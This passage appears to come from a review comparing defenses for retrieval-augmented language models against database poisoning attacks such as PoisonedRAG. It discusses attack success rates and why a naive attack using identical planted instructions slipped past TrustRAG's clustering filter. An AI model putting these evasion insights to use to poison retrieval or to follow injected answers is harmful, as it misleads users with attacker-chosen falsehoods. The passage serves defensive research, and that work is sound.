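| GuardRAG | 50% | 30% | 70% |
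| TrustRAG | 60% | 58% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 80% | 57% | 8% |
| RAGDefender | 80% | 84% | 18% |

At a poisoned share of 80%, RobustRAG's attack success rate differs by 27 points between two papers. Its accuracy is more than twice as high in the GuardRAG paper as in the TrustRAG paper, even at a lower poisoned share. In the TrustRAG paper, RobustRAG answered only 45% of the questions correctly without any attack, so the gap must partly come from how the researchers set up RobustRAG. A filter could look much better in one paper than in another simply because the defense it was compared with did worse there.

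Running times vary even more. Zhou and colleagues report that the complete TrustRAG system took 19.9 seconds for 100 questions from Natural Questions, using two data-center graphics processors. Jin and colleagues report 19.9 seconds for a single question, using one consumer graphics card. These times aren't directly comparable, but the slowdown relative to an undefended system on the same hardware was similar in both papers. TrustRAG took 2.2 times as long in the first test and 2.4 times as long in the second.

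### What happened when others ran TrustRAG

Jin and colleagues ran TrustRAG's official code against nine attacks on six databases. Their results against black-box PoisonedRAG closely match those of TrustRAG's designers, Zhou and colleagues. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowered the poisoned share of the search results from 98.0% to 1.0% in Jin and colleagues' test, and from 95.8% to 1.0% in Zhou and colleagues' test of poisoned texts that include the question. On HotpotQA, both groups found a drop from nearly 100% to zero. These results are good evidence that the clustering stage works when an attacker plants five similar texts.

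A much simpler attack got past it. The naive attack plants a plain instruction to give the false answer.

| Database | Poisoned share, no defense | Poisoned share, TrustRAG | ASR, no defense | ASR, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.8% | 87.2% | 95% | 2% |
| HotpotQA | 99.8% | 99.0% | 95% | 8% |
| FiQA | 99.2% | 97.0% | 99% | 7% |
| ArguAna | 79.8% | 0.0% | 22% | 6% |
| SciFact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 14% |
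| FEVER | 97.8% | 93.2% | 97% | 18% |

On five of the six databases, TrustRAG's filter left nearly all the naive attack's poisoned passages in place. Jin and colleagues don't explain this, but it is probably because the attack's five texts for a question are identical, and K-means can't divide identical points into two groups. On ArguAna, about one in five search results was benign, so K-means could form a second group, and TrustRAG removed every poisoned passage. Three other instruction attacks vary their templates, and TrustRAG reduced their poisoned share to 3.2% or less on every database.

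The ASR still fell to 2% on Natural Questions, so something other than the clustering stage must have stopped the attack. TrustRAG's second stage is the obvious candidate, because it prompts the language model to ignore documents that dictate an answer, and the naive attack does only that. If the test had reported only ASR, the cluster filter would have appeared to work.

ASR and detection can rank two defenses in opposite orders. On FEVER, with black-box PoisonedRAG, TrustRAG left 0.4% of the search results poisoned and had an ASR of 17%, while CleanBase left 12.4% poisoned and had an ASR of 6%. Most of TrustRAG's 17% must come from something other than poisoned passages, plausibly because TrustRAG also removes useful passages and leaves the model to guess. Fact-checking has few possible verdicts, so a wrong guess can easily match the attacker's answer.

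Chen and colleagues tested their attack, which uses deliberately varied texts, against eight defenses in a single setup. The eight include TrustRAG and RAGDefender but not GuardRAG or CleanBase. Each defense was configured the same way for every attack. In the main comparison with PoisonedRAG, both attacks also used the same questions, false answers and number of planted texts, and the same language model wrote the planted texts. Apart from clustering filters, the new attack made its largest gains against defenses that look for conflicts between passages.

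The outside tests by Kumar and Sahaym and by Zhurekbay and colleagues, described in earlier sections, were harsher on TrustRAG.

### The same texts and the same kind of question

Many of these results depend on one attack, PoisonedRAG, and a few hundred questions. Jiao and colleagues used the released PoisonedRAG black-box texts unchanged and built their white-box texts from the same material. Jin and colleagues ran the released PoisonedRAG code with its default settings. The main tests of TrustRAG and RAGDefender also used PoisonedRAG. If its texts are unusually easy to cluster, all four filters will look better than they would against other attacks. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had used its own attack.

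The questions are also similar, since most have a short factual answer that a program can search for. The main exceptions are in CleanBase's tests, which include databases of financial texts, arguments and scientific claims. Zhou and colleagues also use RedditQA, a question set meant to represent real-world conditions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that RAGDefender has been little tested on multilingual or multimodal databases.

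The main tests of all four filters use fixed databases rather than live web search or an AI agent's memory. Jiao and colleagues cite AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memory and knowledge bases, but didn't test GuardRAG against it. GuardRAG's detection rates may not carry over to live search, because the team calibrated its distance limit on clean copies of the databases they tested, and the open web has no clean copy. CleanBase scans a database in advance, which isn't possible with the open web.

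None of the four papers measures how detection changes with document length. In a passage of two or three sentences, a false claim and its wording account for much of the embedding. In a long document, the same claim would probably affect the embedding much less, so several poisoned documents about different subjects might not form a cluster.
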